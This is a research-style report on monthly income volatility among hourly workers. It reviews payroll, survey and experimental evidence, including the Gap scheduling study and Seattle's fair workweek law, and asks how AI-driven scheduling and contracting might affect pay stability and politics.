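# Household income volatility under AI-driven labor disruption and its political consequences

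## What income volatility is and how AI could raise it

Income volatility is how much a person's or household's income changes from one year, quarter or month to the next. Monthly changes matter most for paying bills, since rent and loan payments are mostly due every month. In the United States, 30 percent of adults had income that varied at least occasionally during 2025, and 11 percent struggled to pay bills because of it, according to *Income and Expenses*, which reports results from the Federal Reserve's household survey. EconoFact's *The Financial and Psychological Costs of Income Volatility* lists causes such as seasonal work, irregular hours, tips, layoffs, illness and government benefits that start and stop.

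Artificial intelligence (AI) changes how firms use labor, which could make pay less steady even if the number of jobs stays roughly the same. Most debate about AI and work is about job losses, but this harm would show up as overdrafts and late rent, with little change in the unemployment rate.

### What volatility is not

A worker who earns $1,500 every month is poor but has no income volatility, while high earners can have a lot of it. Brewer, Cominetti and Jenkins (2025), in *What Do We Know About Income and Earnings Volatility?*, used British tax records to track monthly pay and found the largest swings in the top tenth and the bottom tenth of earners. They attributed the swings at the top to bonuses and those at the bottom to unstable hours.

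AI can also affect the level of pay and its steadiness separately. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI*, reported a theory from Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo that AI holds wages down while the number of jobs stays the same. If Slok is right, workers earn less, but their pay could be just as steady as before.

Income volatility is how much a person's income changes from month to month, whereas inequality is the difference in income between people. Unemployment, which means having no work and looking for some, causes volatility, but pay can also vary widely for someone who never loses a job. Economists call that kind of volatility earnings instability.

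Earnings risk, the part of future pay changes that a worker can neither foresee nor choose, is the hardest of these to separate. A teacher who gets no pay in August has volatile income but little risk, while an office worker who earns the same salary every month but might lose the job in spring has stable income and high risk.

Caplin, Gregory and colleagues (2026) tried to measure earnings risk directly in *Subjective Earnings Risk*. In January 2021 they asked 10,942 employed Danes how likely they were to stay in, quit or lose their jobs, and what they would earn in each case. Respondents dragged 20 balls into six pay ranges to show how likely each range was. The researchers then linked the answers to official records. The risk that individuals perceived was two to six times smaller than the records alone would suggest, because people know things about their own future that the records don't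 show.

So a rise in measured volatility doesn't prove that workers are worse off. But the Danish survey asked about pay over a year, so it's a poor guide to whether a waiter knows next month's shifts.

### Two workers on $48,000

Suppose two workers each earn $48,000 a year. One gets $4,000 every month, while the other's monthly pay alternates between $5,200 and $2,800.

Ordinary percentages describe the alternating worker badly. The drop from $5,200 to $2,800 is 46 percent and the rise back is 86 percent, although both are $2,400. Researchers therefore often use the symmetric percent change, also called the arc percent change:

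(this month's income − last month's income) ÷ the average of the two

Here that is $2,400 ÷ $4,000, or 60 percent in either direction. The measure can also include people who lose or find jobs, because going from no pay to any pay counts as a 200 percent change.

A second common measure, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of monthly income over the whole year divided by average monthly income. The alternating worker's income is always $1,200 above or below the $4,000 average, so the coefficient is 0.30. The steady worker scores zero on both measures.

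If both workers have fixed bills of $3,200 a month, the steady worker has $800 left over every month. The alternating worker has $2,000 left over in high months and is $400 short in low months. Over the year, both have $9,600 left after bills.

A household could cover its low months by saving $400 from each high month, but it would fall short if the job began in a low month or a car repair used up the surplus. If the bank then charged, say, $35 for one overdraft in each of six low months, the fees would total $210 a year, which is under half a percent of income, though missed rent could cost far more.

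This worker also has it easier than most because the pattern is perfectly predictable. If a coin toss set each month's pay instead, average pay would still be $4,000, but any three-month stretch would have a one in eight chance of being all low months. The worker would need $1,200 in savings to get through such a stretch.

### Shocks that reverse and shocks that last

The alternating worker faces transitory shocks, meaning changes in income that soon reverse. A persistent shock lasts for years. A third worker faces a persistent shock when their pay falls from $4,000 to $2,800 in July after a demotion and stays there.

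| | Steady | Alternating | Demoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, first year | $48,000 | $48,000 | $40,800 |
| Income, second year | $48,000 | $48,000 | $33,600 |
| Average size of monthly change, first year (symmetric) | 0% | 60% | 3% |
| Coefficient of variation, first year | 0 | 0.30 | 0.18 |

By either measure, the demoted worker looks steadier than the alternating one but is much worse off. If the demoted worker saved the whole $800 monthly surplus from January to June, the $4,800 would cover the $400 monthly shortfall for twelve months, after which spending would have to fall.

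Consumption smoothing means trying to keep spending steady while income moves. Households do this by borrowing, getting help from others and drawing on liquid savings, which they can spend at once. In theory it works for transitory shocks and fails for persistent ones. Blundell, Pistaferri and Preston (2008), in *Consumption Inequality and Partial Insurance*, tested this on American couples from the late 1970s to the early 1990s. Transitory shocks had no effect on spending except among poor households. Permanent shocks did affect spending, though taxes, benefits and a partner's work softened the effect. The sample included only stable marriages headed by men aged 30 to 65, which leaves out many of the people with the least to fall back on.

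Using monthly bank records, Ganong, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Wealth, Race, and Consumption Smoothing of Typical Income Shocks* that households cut spending by about 2 percent when their pay falls 10 percent, an elasticity of 0.21. Spending by Black and Hispanic households was twice as sensitive to typical monthly income shocks as spending by White households, and differences in wealth accounted for nearly all of the gap.

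A partner's pay can also reduce volatility. If the alternating worker's spouse earns a steady $4,000, household income moves between $9,200 and $6,800, and the symmetric change halves to 30 percent. *Earnings Risk in the Household* (Pruitt and Turner, 2018) found in US tax records that households insure much of the risk facing the main earner. In Norway, *Monthly Earnings Volatility and Household Pooling* (Andresen, Kostøl and colleagues, 2025) found that combining household members' earnings cut monthly volatility by 12 to 35 percent.

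American bank data point the other way: Ganong, Noel and colleagues (2025), in *Earnings Instability*, found that other jobs in the household did almost nothing to offset swings in one job. Part of the difference may be that one bank's records can leave out a partner who banks elsewhere. In any case pooling only works if the partners' bad months fall at different times, and two people in the same AI-exposed occupation may not have that luck. (AI exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. It doesn't show that anyone lost a job.)

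### Why the usual statistics miss it

The steady worker and the alternating worker both earn $48,000 a year, so they look identical in yearly data. Some British studies instead compare one month's income with income in the same month a year later. For the alternating worker, both figures are $5,200, so the measured change is zero.

Brewer and colleagues report that earnings volatility in the United States is high by international standards but has been flat over the past decade. Almost all of that evidence is annual, so it could miss growth in monthly swings. Ganong and colleagues found in US payroll records that these swings mostly reverse, which means they can grow without changing yearly totals much.

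Employment figures are even cruder. Under the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Concepts and Definitions (CPS)*, the main US household survey of work counts people as employed if they did at least one hour of paid work in the survey week. The Bureau applies a similar one-hour rule to its separate count of payroll jobs.

If the alternating worker earns $25 an hour with no overtime premium, a high month means 208 hours of work and a low month 112, or roughly 48 and 26 hours a week. The worker counts as employed throughout. A low month might show up in U-6, the broadest official measure of underused labor, which includes people working part time because business is slack. But U-6 doesn't measure how much pay they lost. The economist Peter Ganong, quoted by the University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy, said, "For many workers, the problem isn't losing a job—it's losing hours."

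SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, calculated that unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. That is decent evidence against large AI job losses so far, but it doesn't show whether paychecks have become less steady. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a think tank, points out that there is no detailed, real-time public data on how AI is affecting workers.

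### How AI could raise volatility

AI could raise income volatility most directly by making workers' hours less stable. A shop that can only guess at demand a week ahead might schedule six people every afternoon. With software that predicts a quiet Tuesday, the manager can send two of them home, which saves the shop their wages and leaves them with less pay that week. Employers already change hours often. CEPR, a Washington think tank, estimates that about two-thirds of hourly workers have month-to-month schedule changes driven by their employer. It is a reasonable inference that AI will make these changes more frequent.

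AI could also turn jobs into contract work. Once a firm has split a job into tasks to see which ones software can do, it can hire freelancers for the rest as needed. In the Federal Reserve survey, 58 percent of self-employed adults had income that varied from month to month, against 28 percent of people who worked for someone else. Twenty-two percent of the self-employed had struggled to pay bills because their income varied, against 10 percent of employees, and some gap remained after controlling for income. Part of the difference probably reflects who chooses self-employment.

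The AI industry also creates contract work. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the tech workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, collects accounts from American data workers, who help train AI systems. They describe waiting for tasks and losing access to work. A campaigning report like this can show that the problem exists, but not how common it is.

If an algorithm set pay, the hourly rate would vary as well as the hours. A platform that pays more when customers are plentiful might raise the alternating worker's rate to $27.50 in busy months and cut it to $22.50 in slack ones. Monthly pay would then move between $5,720 and $2,520, and the symmetric change would rise from 60 to 78 percent. If the two rates were swapped, so that the worker earned more per hour when hours were scarce, the change would be 41 percent.

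Longer gaps between jobs are a rarer but larger problem than the others. In a survey by Caplin and colleagues, Danes expected to spend 6.8 months out of work after a layoff and 4.5 months after quitting. If AI reduces demand for a skill everywhere at once, finding similar work should take longer.

Historical data give some reason to doubt this. In *Is the AI Boom Volatility-Biased Technological Change?*, Muñoz Henao and Sly (2026) found that from 1997 to 2024, employment was 15 to 23 percent more volatile in the US occupations where people now use AI. Workers there also switched jobs more often, and unemployed people found work at a rate about 15 percent higher, which suggests more frequent moves with shorter gaps. However, the data track jobs rather than pay, and they mostly predate today's AI tools, so they show which occupations now use AI but very little about its effects.

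The last route is performance pay. Software that logs every call resolved or sale closed makes output cheaper to measure, so employers can more easily offer bonuses and commissions. This is probably the least worrying of the five routes, because salaried pay usually rises when it changes, and people with large bonuses tend to expect them. More performance pay could raise measured volatility a good deal without causing households to miss bills.

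### How AI could lower it

The forecasting software that lets a manager send workers home could also let the manager publish a reliable schedule a month ahead. How managers use it depends on who pays when a forecast is wrong. If employers can cancel shifts at no cost, they will mostly use better forecasts to cut hours.

AI might also make side work easier to find and do. At $25 an hour, the alternating worker needs 16 extra hours to close the $400 gap in a low month. But if side work is scarce in the same months, it makes the swings bigger. Measured volatility in Norway rose when Andresen and colleagues included multiple jobs and spells without work. AI could also shorten the gaps between jobs by matching people to vacancies faster. Reasoning alone can't establish the size of the net effect, or even whether it would raise or lower volatility.

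### The argument in four premises

The case that AI will unsettle politics by unsettling paychecks has four steps:

1. AI raises income volatility.
2. Higher volatility raises debt and harms wellbeing.
3. People notice the change and blame AI for it.
4. This changes how they vote or which policies they demand.

The argument requires all four steps to hold. Someone who gives each step a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about a 24 percent chance.

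The steps in the argument also have to be about the same kind of income change, and it is easy to mix up different kinds by accident. The best-known evidence on income losses and politics comes from the China shock, the rapid rise of Chinese imports from the 1990s that closed many factories in rich countries. Workers who lost those factory jobs suffered lasting losses, so how they voted is weak evidence of how a cashier whose hours keep changing would vote.

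The third step looks weakest for monthly swings in pay. A cashier who loses a shift may blame a manager or a slow week and never learn that software drew up the schedule, whereas a worker whose employer cites AI when announcing layoffs can easily make the connection. The most common changes in pay may therefore be the hardest to attribute to AI. The fourth step could happen without the first two, since people who fear for their income can demand limits on AI well before that income changes.

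## Hourly workers: paychecks that change every month

About 60 percent of American workers earn an hourly wage, and in 11 months out of 12 their pay differs from the month before. Those figures come from *Earnings Instability*, Ganong and colleagues' analysis of payroll records from 2010 to 2023. Most of that period came before generative AI, so the study can't show how AI affects pay. It's still the best evidence on how unsteady hourly pay already was, who makes it unsteady and how that hurts workers.

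### Measuring a paycheck

The records come from a payroll company that handles 2 to 4 million workers at a time, and the researchers used a 1 percent random sample of its client firms. The records include pay, overtime and bonuses for each paycheck, along with hours and wage rates for hourly staff. Most of the firms are small, so the researchers repeated the analysis on Chase bank customers, who work for firms of all sizes, and found nearly identical swings in pay. The bank records also cover spending and checking balances.

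A worker who gets $800 every Friday has four paydays in most months and five in the rest, so monthly pay varies between $3,200 and $4,000 even when the job stays the same. The worker still has to pay rent in the four-payday months but can predict when they will come. To avoid counting these calendar differences as volatility, the researchers measured average pay per paycheck in each month. They also left out the first and last month of every job, when someone may have worked only a few days.

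The researchers then took each worker's median absolute change, which is the middle value when the monthly changes are ranked by size, ignoring whether they were up or down. The more familiar standard deviation gives a lot of weight to rare, large payments. A salaried worker whose only variation is a yearly bonus worth one month's pay has a standard deviation of 29 percent, the same as an hourly worker whose hours jump around all year. The bonus earner's median change is zero, and the median is a better guide to who has trouble paying the rent.

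The median can miss rare drops in pay, though. A worker whose pay collapsed for one month a year and otherwise stayed the same would also score zero. The study also leaves out layoffs because it covers only continuing jobs.

### How much hourly pay moves

| | All workers | Hourly | Salaried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months in which pay changed | 70% | 92% | 35% |
| Median monthly change in pay | 5% | 9% | 0% |
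| Change in the most volatile quarter of months | 17% or more | 21% or more | 6% or more |
| Months in which the wage rate or base salary changed | 10% | 12% | 7% |
| Months in which pay moved by more than the usual checking balance | 20% | 26% | 13% |

For an hourly worker who makes about $3,000 a month, pay typically changes by $270 from one month to the next, and in one month out of four it changes by at least $630. Changes in wage rates explain little of this. Hours changed in 90 percent of months, and the swings in hours were almost as large as the swings in pay.

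Hourly workers' pay falls nearly as often as it rises. Ganong and colleagues compared each month's pay with the median of the previous three months and found hourly pay down by more than 10 percent in 15 percent of months and up by more than 10 percent in 20 percent. When salaried pay changes, it mostly rises, because of bonuses and commissions.

Full-time hourly workers had steadier pay, but their median change in pay was still 6 percent. Pay also varied less for workers with higher wages, though the median change was still 7 percent in the highest-paid quarter of hourly workers, compared with 11 percent in the lowest-paid quarter.

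Most of these swings fade within months. The researchers estimated that about 57 percent of a change carries over into the next month. On average, a $300 shortfall in March would shrink to about $170 in April, $100 in May and $10 by September.

### Who changes the hours

Pay swings would matter less if workers chose them, so Ganong and colleagues tested several benign explanations. Recurring seasonal patterns accounted for only 3 to 13 percent of the variation in hourly workers' pay changes. Unpaid leave also explained little. Full-time hourly workers take about six and a half days of it a year. Even assuming that all of it fell in each worker's slackest pay periods, which exaggerates its effect, adding those hours back cut the median change only from 6 to 5 percent. Men and women had similar volatility whether or not they had children, which makes childcare an unlikely cause.

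That left employers as the explanation for the changes in hours. In firms with at least 20 hourly workers, the total hours of the staff who stayed on changed by 3.8 percent in the median month and by 8 percent or more in a quarter of months. One person's sick day hardly affects the total at a firm that size, so the researchers treated these movements as changes in the firm's demand for labor.

To estimate how much of each worker's volatility comes from changes in the firm's total hours, the researchers calculated how the worker's hours would have changed if that total had stayed constant. Suppose a shop has three cashiers, and in one month the first loses 4 hours while the other two gain 6 each, so the shop's total rises by 8. The method attributes 4 hours of that rise to each of the two cashiers whose hours went up. Without the rise, the three changes would have been −4, +2 and +2, which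 add up to zero. Applying this adjustment to every firm cut the median worker's typical change in hours from 8.4 to 3.5 percent, and the mean from 10.9 to 5.9 percent. The researchers therefore conclude that about half of the swings come from changes in firms' total hours. They call this a back-of-the-envelope estimate, and other ways of dividing the 8 hours would give other answers.

Their other approach doesn't need that assumption. They followed hourly workers who moved between firms. If volatility came from the workers' own habits and circumstances, someone who left a steady employer for an erratic one would keep their steady hours. In fact volatility jumped at the move, with no drift beforehand, and it fell by a similar amount for people who went the other way. Going from the steadiest tenth of employers to the middle of the range raised a worker's typical monthly change in pay from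 4.6 to 11.8 percent. The median worker in this analysis had a typical change of 11.9 percent, so the employer accounts for about 60 percent of it. (This is higher than the 9 percent in the table because it counts each worker once, however long the job lasted, while the table counts months.)

The estimate from workers who changed firms is close to the cashier method's. Moving from a firm with typical swings in total hours to one with none would cut a worker's volatility by 4.2 percentage points. These swings explained about two-thirds of the differences between employers, and scheduling practices probably explain much of the rest.

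The weakness of this evidence is that people choose when and where to move. A student starting college may look for a job with changeable hours, and volatility would then jump at the move because of the student's choice. Differences between workers also mattered a good deal, especially for the most extreme swings. But other evidence points to employers too. Brookings, a Washington think tank, found in Federal Reserve survey data that almost 40 percent of low-income households had irregular schedules, in two-thirds of those cases at the employer's request. Among high-income households, 23 percent had irregular schedules, about half of them at the employer's request.

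Employers can cause swings in pay without being careless. A caterer with few bookings has fewer hours to give out, and would have to absorb the loss itself to keep pay steady.

### Spending and quitting

In theory, households can use savings to keep their spending steady through income swings that fade this quickly. Ganong and colleagues tested this with the Chase records by comparing changes in hourly workers' income with changes in their spending on everyday goods and services. Where typical income changes were 10 percentage points larger, typical spending changes were 2.3 points larger.

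The causation behind that correlation could run backward, since someone with a broken car may work extra shifts to pay for repairs. The researchers therefore used the average volatility at the worker's firm, which one person's broken car can't affect, as an instrumental variable (an outside source of variation used to isolate cause). The estimate barely changed, at 2.4 points. It fell to 1.5 when they followed the same people from one employer to another, and to 1.2 among people who stayed while their firm's volatility changed. These last two figures deserve more trust because they compare workers with themselves, which removes lasting differences between cautious and carefree people.

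The link was stronger for households with little savings, as one would expect if they were running out of money. It was almost absent among salaried workers.

Hourly workers also leave volatile jobs faster. Compared with a job where pay never changes, typical hourly volatility raised the rate of leaving by 38 percent. That figure covers all departures, because only about half of firms consistently record why people leave. In the firms that do, nearly all of the extra departures were quits. A bad manager could cause both erratic schedules and resignations, so the researchers also looked at salaried staff in the same firms, who have the same management but steadier pay. An employer's volatility raised departures almost three times as much among hourly workers as among salaried ones. This supports the idea that volatile pay causes workers to leave, though something else about these firms may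 account for part of the effect.

### What steadiness is worth

The most widely repeated claim is that a typical hourly worker would give up 4 to 11 percent of their income to have pay as stable as a salaried worker's. For someone earning $48,000, that is $1,920 to $5,280 a year. The range combines the results of two quite different calculations.

The upper end is based on how often workers quit. If volatility raises departures by 38 percent, removing it would cut them by 28 percent. The researchers assumed, from earlier studies, that a 1 percent raise cuts departures by 3 percent, so a raise of about 9 percent would keep as many people as removing the volatility. Variations on this calculation gave 9 to 11 percent. The estimate halves if departures respond twice as strongly to wages, which is one reading of the same literature. It also reflects everything people dislike about changing hours,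 including rearranging childcare as well as unsteady pay.

The lower end, 4 to 7 percent, comes from spending. It uses a formula that the economist Robert Lucas published in 1987 in a book on business cycles:

share of income a person would give up = ½ × risk aversion × variance of spending

Risk aversion measures how much someone dislikes ups and downs, and economists often set it at 2. If the worker from the previous section, whose pay alternates between $5,200 and $2,800, spent each paycheck as it came, the standard deviation of spending would be 30 percent of its average. The variance, which is the standard deviation squared, would be 0.09, and the cost would be ½ × 2 × 0.09, or 9 percent of income, which is $4,320 a year. If the worker's spending instead moved by 2 percent for every 10 percent change in pay, roughly what earlier bank data suggested, the standard deviation would be 6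 percent and the cost about 0.4 percent of income, or $170 a year.

The study's figure is surprisingly high, since most households are much closer to the second case. Its typical hourly worker's income varies by about 22 percent, and the spending estimate implies that this adds only around 5 points to the variation in spending. Those 5 points alone would cost 0.3 percent of income.

The researchers' estimate is larger because spending also varies for reasons unrelated to pay, such as car repairs, medical bills and vacations. Because the variation is squared, each extra percentage point adds more to the cost when variation is already high. The published estimates imply a starting variation of about 67 percent. Going from 67 to 72 percent raises the variance by 0.07, which brings the cost to 7 percent.

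It is unclear how much a household suffers from that 67 percent, because people who stock up on groceries don't eat them all in the month they buy them. Ganong and colleagues report that estimating everything directly in variances gives nearly the same answer, so the conversion has little effect on the result. But they concede that risk aversion may be lower over a single month, and with a value of 1 the range would fall to about 2 to 4 percent.

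Ganong and colleagues seem to have become more cautious about their result. In the September 2025 abstract, they wrote of "causal evidence" and a high willingness to pay for stability. They dropped both phrases from the current abstract but still report that unstable earnings increase spending volatility and quitting. Those two effects look solid, but the estimated willingness to pay for stability is much less certain.

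The exact amounts are uncertain, but poorer workers would give up a larger share of their income to avoid volatility. Using the spending method, the researchers estimated that a worker at the 10th percentile of income would give up about 7 percent of it to remove the volatility typical at that level, compared with about 2 percent at the 90th percentile. The gap between good and bad jobs is therefore larger than wage statistics show.

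### Missed bills and debt

In the Federal Reserve's *Economic Hardships*, 16 percent of adults had not paid all their bills in full the month before. The share was 34 percent for families with incomes under $25,000 and 7 percent for those with $100,000 or more. These figures include bills missed for any reason. The 11 percent of adults in the same survey who blamed varying income are a better guide to the effect of volatility, but they were judging the cause themselves, and surveys can't settle what volatility causes.

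Income volatility does the most damage when income is also low. Brookings found that about two-thirds of low-income households with volatile income in the 2023 survey had trouble paying bills because of it, 3.5 times the rate for high-income households with volatile income. The survey may count both a banker whose bonus varies and a waiter whose shifts vary as having volatile income.

The most direct numbers on debt come from CEPR, which pooled the Federal Reserve surveys from 2018 to 2022. It compared workers whose income varied with workers whose income didn't, adjusting for demographics, job and state. Those with varying income were 3.1 percentage points more likely to have unsecured debt, meaning medical debt or a credit card balance they couldn't pay off in full. They were also 7.3 points more likely to have gone without medical care because of the cost.

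The debt result is weaker evidence for the second step in hourly work than the results on spending and quitting. Nearly half of all the workers had such debt, so 3.1 points is a small difference, and the measure ignores how much people owed. CEPR implies that varying income raises the chance of debt, but illness could explain both, since it can cut someone's hours and leave them with a hospital bill in the same month. Varying income may still increase debt despite these problems with the evidence.

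The payroll study excludes months without any pay, which also matter for the poorest workers. Brookings used a Census Bureau survey that follows people across jobs and gaps in work. In 2021 and 2022, the coefficient of variation of monthly earnings averaged 84 percent in the bottom fifth of earners and 34 percent in the middle three-fifths. People in the bottom fifth had no earnings for an average of five and a half months of the two years, and steadier shifts would not help in those months.

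### Britain and Denmark

Pay swings are smaller in the two other rich countries with comparable records. Among British employees with work in two consecutive months, 43 percent had effectively no change in pay, compared with 30 percent of months in the American records (Brewer, Cominetti and Jenkins 2025, *Unstable Pay*). Still, 15 percent of the British employees had a change of more than a quarter.

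The British researchers called pay "erratic" if it was at least 25 percent above or below a worker's own average in four or more months of the year. Among people in continuous work, 14 percent had erratic pay, compared with 30 percent in the lowest-paid tenth and 27 percent in hospitality. Hospitality employers make heavy use of zero-hours contracts, which guarantee no work. The tax records don't identify who has such a contract, so the link between these contracts and erratic pay is inferred from comparing industries.

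Danish pay is steadier still. *High Frequency Income Dynamics* (Druedahl, Graber and Jørgensen 2021) followed 400,000 men from 2011 to 2018 and found that about half had no change in pay from one month to the next. The sample included only men with a strong attachment to work, which probably leaves out the least steady earners. Ganong and colleagues think the gap with the United States exists mainly because Denmark has fewer hourly workers. If they are right, the kind of contract has a large effect on how steady pay is. Danish firms presumably face slow months too, so they must be absorbing more of the loss themselves or cutting costs in some other way.

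### Has pay become less steady since the 1970s?

Monthly records don't go back far enough to show whether earnings have become less stable, so economists have argued over yearly ones. In 1994, Peter Gottschalk and Robert Moffitt's *The Growth of Earnings Instability in the U.S. Labor Market* argued that men's earnings had become less stable, using a survey that had interviewed the same families since the late 1960s. Studies based on tax and other official records didn't always find the same trend, and *Reconciling Trends in U.S. Male Earnings Volatility* (Moffitt, Abowd and colleagues, 2022) tried to resolve the differences between the two kinds of data. The British review discussed in the previous section concluded that American volatility is high but has been flat over the past decade. Most of this evidence is consistent with volatility that rose in the 1970s and 1980s and later stopped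 rising.

Part of the disagreement is about whom to count. Among all British workers, including those who moved in and out of work, the standard deviation of yearly pay changes fell from 65 percent in 1998 to 54 percent in 2023, as fewer people lost or changed jobs. Among people in work throughout, Brewer and colleagues found essentially no change in 25 years.

The dispute over yearly income also has little bearing on monthly swings. Ganong and colleagues tested four standard economic models that use yearly data to infer changes within the year. Under these models, the largest tenth of monthly changes would start at 10 to 13 percent, but in the payroll records it starts at 39 percent. One older study cited by Brookings found that monthly income volatility rose around 2000, but attributed the rise mostly to people relying less on public assistance and more on earnings. In Britain, where monthly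 records exist, *Tracking Pay* (Brewer, Clark and colleagues, 2025) found no sustained change in monthly volatility in the five years from 2014.

Hourly workers have the most frequent swings in earnings, but the risk of lasting changes may have grown more among other workers. In *Changing Income Risk across the US Skill Distribution*, Braxton, Herkenhoff and colleagues (2021) separated the persistent part of each person's earnings from the temporary part. In a conference draft, Braxton and colleagues reported that the risk of persistent changes had risen, with the rise concentrated among high-skill workers. The lasting loss of earnings that goes with a full year of unemployment had also grown by half.

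### Where AI comes in

The jobs with the least steady pay and the jobs most exposed to AI appear to overlap little. The usual measures of AI exposure are highest in office and professional work, where most people earn salaries. Ganong and colleagues found the least volatility in finance and insurance, professional and scientific services, and information, which all involve many tasks that language models can do. In the latest Federal Reserve survey, one in four workers used generative AI on the job, and people with graduate degrees were more than four times as likely to do so as those with a high school diploma (Washington Times, 2026). However, education is only a rough guide to who earns a salary, and some hourly jobs, such as call center work, are highly exposed.

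If AI takes over tasks in exposed jobs, the likely harm is a layoff or a lower salary, which could last for years. It would affect people whose paychecks have so far been steady. The evidence on swings in hourly workers' paychecks doesn't show what has happened so far to pay in exposed jobs.

AI could also make hourly workers' pay less steady through the scheduling software described in the previous section. Exposure measures would miss this effect, since software may schedule a line cook even if it can't do the cook's job. In the payroll evidence, about half of the swings come from changes in the total hours a firm wants, which better forecasts could tie more closely to demand. The same software could reduce some of the rest by sharing out a given total more evenly, and laws that make employers pay for late schedule changes would encourage them to use it that way.

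The worst case for volatility may be a switch from a salary to hourly pay. Suppose an employer uses AI to break up a salaried job and offers the remaining work by the hour, for the same total pay over the year. If the 4 to 11 percent estimate is roughly right, the worker has in effect taken a pay cut of that size. But the estimate describes people who already work by the hour, and a former salaried worker with more savings would probably lose less.

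## Retail and restaurant schedules: the Seattle law and workers' wellbeing

Payroll records suggest that employers cause about half of the swings in hourly workers' hours, but the records don't show how those workers sleep or feel. Shops and restaurants provide better evidence on that, because researchers surveyed workers while the clothing chain Gap and the city of Seattle made schedules more predictable.

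Most research on retail schedules is about predictability, so it bears on income volatility only indirectly. A teacher who goes unpaid every August has volatile pay that is easy to foresee, while a cashier who works 25 hours every week but learns the days the night before has steady pay and an unpredictable schedule.

### How software turns a sales forecast into shifts

*Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) describes how retail chains build a schedule. For the 20th week of the year, for example, the finance department looks up a store's sales or customer numbers in the same week of the previous year. One formula adjusts that number for business trends and the weather, and another converts it into hours of labor. The software gives hours to full-time staff first and divides the rest among part-timers according to when they are available.

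This order makes part-timers' hours much less steady than the store's. Suppose a store needs 400 hours of work a week, of which full-timers work 280 and eight part-timers share the other 120, or 15 hours each. If the forecast drops by 10 percent, to 360 hours, the full-timers still work 280, and the part-timers share 80 and get 10 each. At $16 an hour, the part-timers' weekly pay falls by a third, from $240 to $160.

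Late schedule changes make income volatility worse. A worker paid $16 an hour loses $96 when a manager cancels a six-hour shift. A worker on call has to keep the day free but earns nothing if the store doesn't call. Someone who learns their hours three days ahead can't easily fill the gaps with a second job. Schneider and Harknett (2026) report in *How Well is Fair Workweek Working?* that, in surveys of service workers from 2023 to 2025, 59 percent regularly got less than two weeks' notice, 26 percent had worked an on-call shift in the past month, and 15 percent had lost an entire shift to a cancellation.

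Customer traffic causes less of the variation in store hours than managers assume. At Gap, changes in traffic explained only 30 percent of the variation in weekly payroll hours. Store managers blamed headquarters for much of the rest. One expected a shipment of 250 boxes and received 11, and another added 100 to 150 hours to prepare for an executive visit announced four days ahead. Software that predicted traffic perfectly would not fix these problems.

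### Schedules, wages and wellbeing

The largest survey on the subject comes from the Shift Project, run by the sociologists Daniel Schneider and Kristen Harknett. Their 2018 working paper, *Consequences of Routine Work Schedule Instability for Worker Health and Wellbeing*, published as a journal article in 2019, analyzed answers from 27,792 hourly workers at 80 large retail and food companies. Schneider and Harknett recruited people through Facebook advertisements offering a chance to win an iPad, then weighted the answers to match the wider workforce. Workers unhappy with their hours may have been more likely to click. To test for this, the researchers ran advertisements with different messages, and the results held up.

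Among workers whose employer had cancelled a shift at short notice in the past month, 65 percent reported psychological distress, compared with less than half of other workers. They were also less likely to be happy, by 58 to 72 percent. About 35 percent of workers with few scheduling problems slept well, compared with 15 percent of those with five or more.

Variation in weekly hours over the past month was the measure closest to income volatility, and it had a weaker link to wellbeing. Nearly 30 percent of workers whose hours varied by 10 percent slept well, compared with 25 percent of those whose hours varied by 70 percent. Workers with more variable hours reported more distress, but variability was not significantly linked to happiness.

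Schneider and Harknett concluded that schedules matter more than wages. They estimate that ending on-call shifts would cut distress by 15 percentage points among the workers affected, while a $4 raise for someone earning $7.25 an hour, an increase of 55 percent, would cut it by 2 points. The estimate for the raise seems too low, because they control for household income, and holding that constant removes much of what a raise does for a family.

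The researchers also examined why bad schedules are associated with distress. Conflict between work and home life could account for 76 percent of the link and money troubles for 42 percent. The two overlap, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent. But three of the four questions used to measure work-home conflict mention work schedules, which partly guarantees a strong result. It is therefore plausible, but not well established, that this conflict matters more than money troubles.

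The survey covers a single point in time, so it can't establish cause. Comparing workers within the same company gave similar results, but managers may still give the worst shifts to people who are already struggling.

### The Gap experiment

Williams and colleagues avoided that problem in their study of 28 Gap stores around San Francisco and Chicago, which ran from November 2015 to August 2016, by randomly assigning 19 of the stores to a package of changes. Managers in those stores overrode the scheduling software to keep shifts at similar times from week to week. They also gave a core group of part-timers a soft guarantee of 20 hours and let staff swap shifts through an app. Some stores got extra staff at busy times.

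Median sales rose by 7 percent in the stores that made the changes, and sales per hour of labor rose by 5 percent. *Doing Well by Doing Good*, the later journal article on the experiment, reports a productivity gain of 5.1 percent. Despite these gains, few chains adopt steadier schedules. The researchers attribute this to scheduling algorithms that leave out costs such as staff turnover and badly run shop floors. Gap itself shortened its notice period from two weeks to ten days when the study ended.

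Workers gained less than the company did. *Stable Scheduling Study Health Outcomes Report* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2019), which drew on surveys that reached 48 percent of eligible staff, found that the package improved workers' ratings of their sleep by 6 to 8 percent. The evidence on stress was mixed, and the package had no overall effect on food insecurity or financial hardship, although about half the workers had reported food insecurity at the start.

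The package probably changed schedules too little for the experiment to show much more. The coefficient of variation of weekly hours averaged 0.71 and fell by only 4 percent, to roughly 0.68, for a worker of average seniority. Total hours didn't rise either. At the experiment's peak, workers averaged 18.3 hours a week in the changed stores and 19.9 in the others. The comparison stores also had to give two weeks' notice of schedules and stop using on-call shifts, because Gap had introduced both rules nationwide, so the experiment can't show what those rules achieve.

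### What Seattle's law changed

Since July 2017, Seattle has required retail and food companies with at least 500 employees worldwide to post schedules 14 days ahead. If they later change the timing of a shift, they owe the worker an extra hour's pay, and if they cancel hours, they owe half the lost wages. They must also pay time and a half if a worker agrees to start a shift less than ten hours after the previous one ends.

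Harknett, Schneider and Irwin (2021), in *Improving health and economic security by reducing work schedule uncertainty*, surveyed covered workers in Seattle before the law and in each of the two years after it, and used difference-in-differences to compare them with workers at the same companies in 24 other metropolitan areas. For example, last-minute schedule changes without extra pay became less common by 19 percentage points in Seattle and by 6 points elsewhere, and they attributed the 13-point difference to the law.

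| Share of covered workers who | Seattle before the law | Estimated effect of the law (points) |
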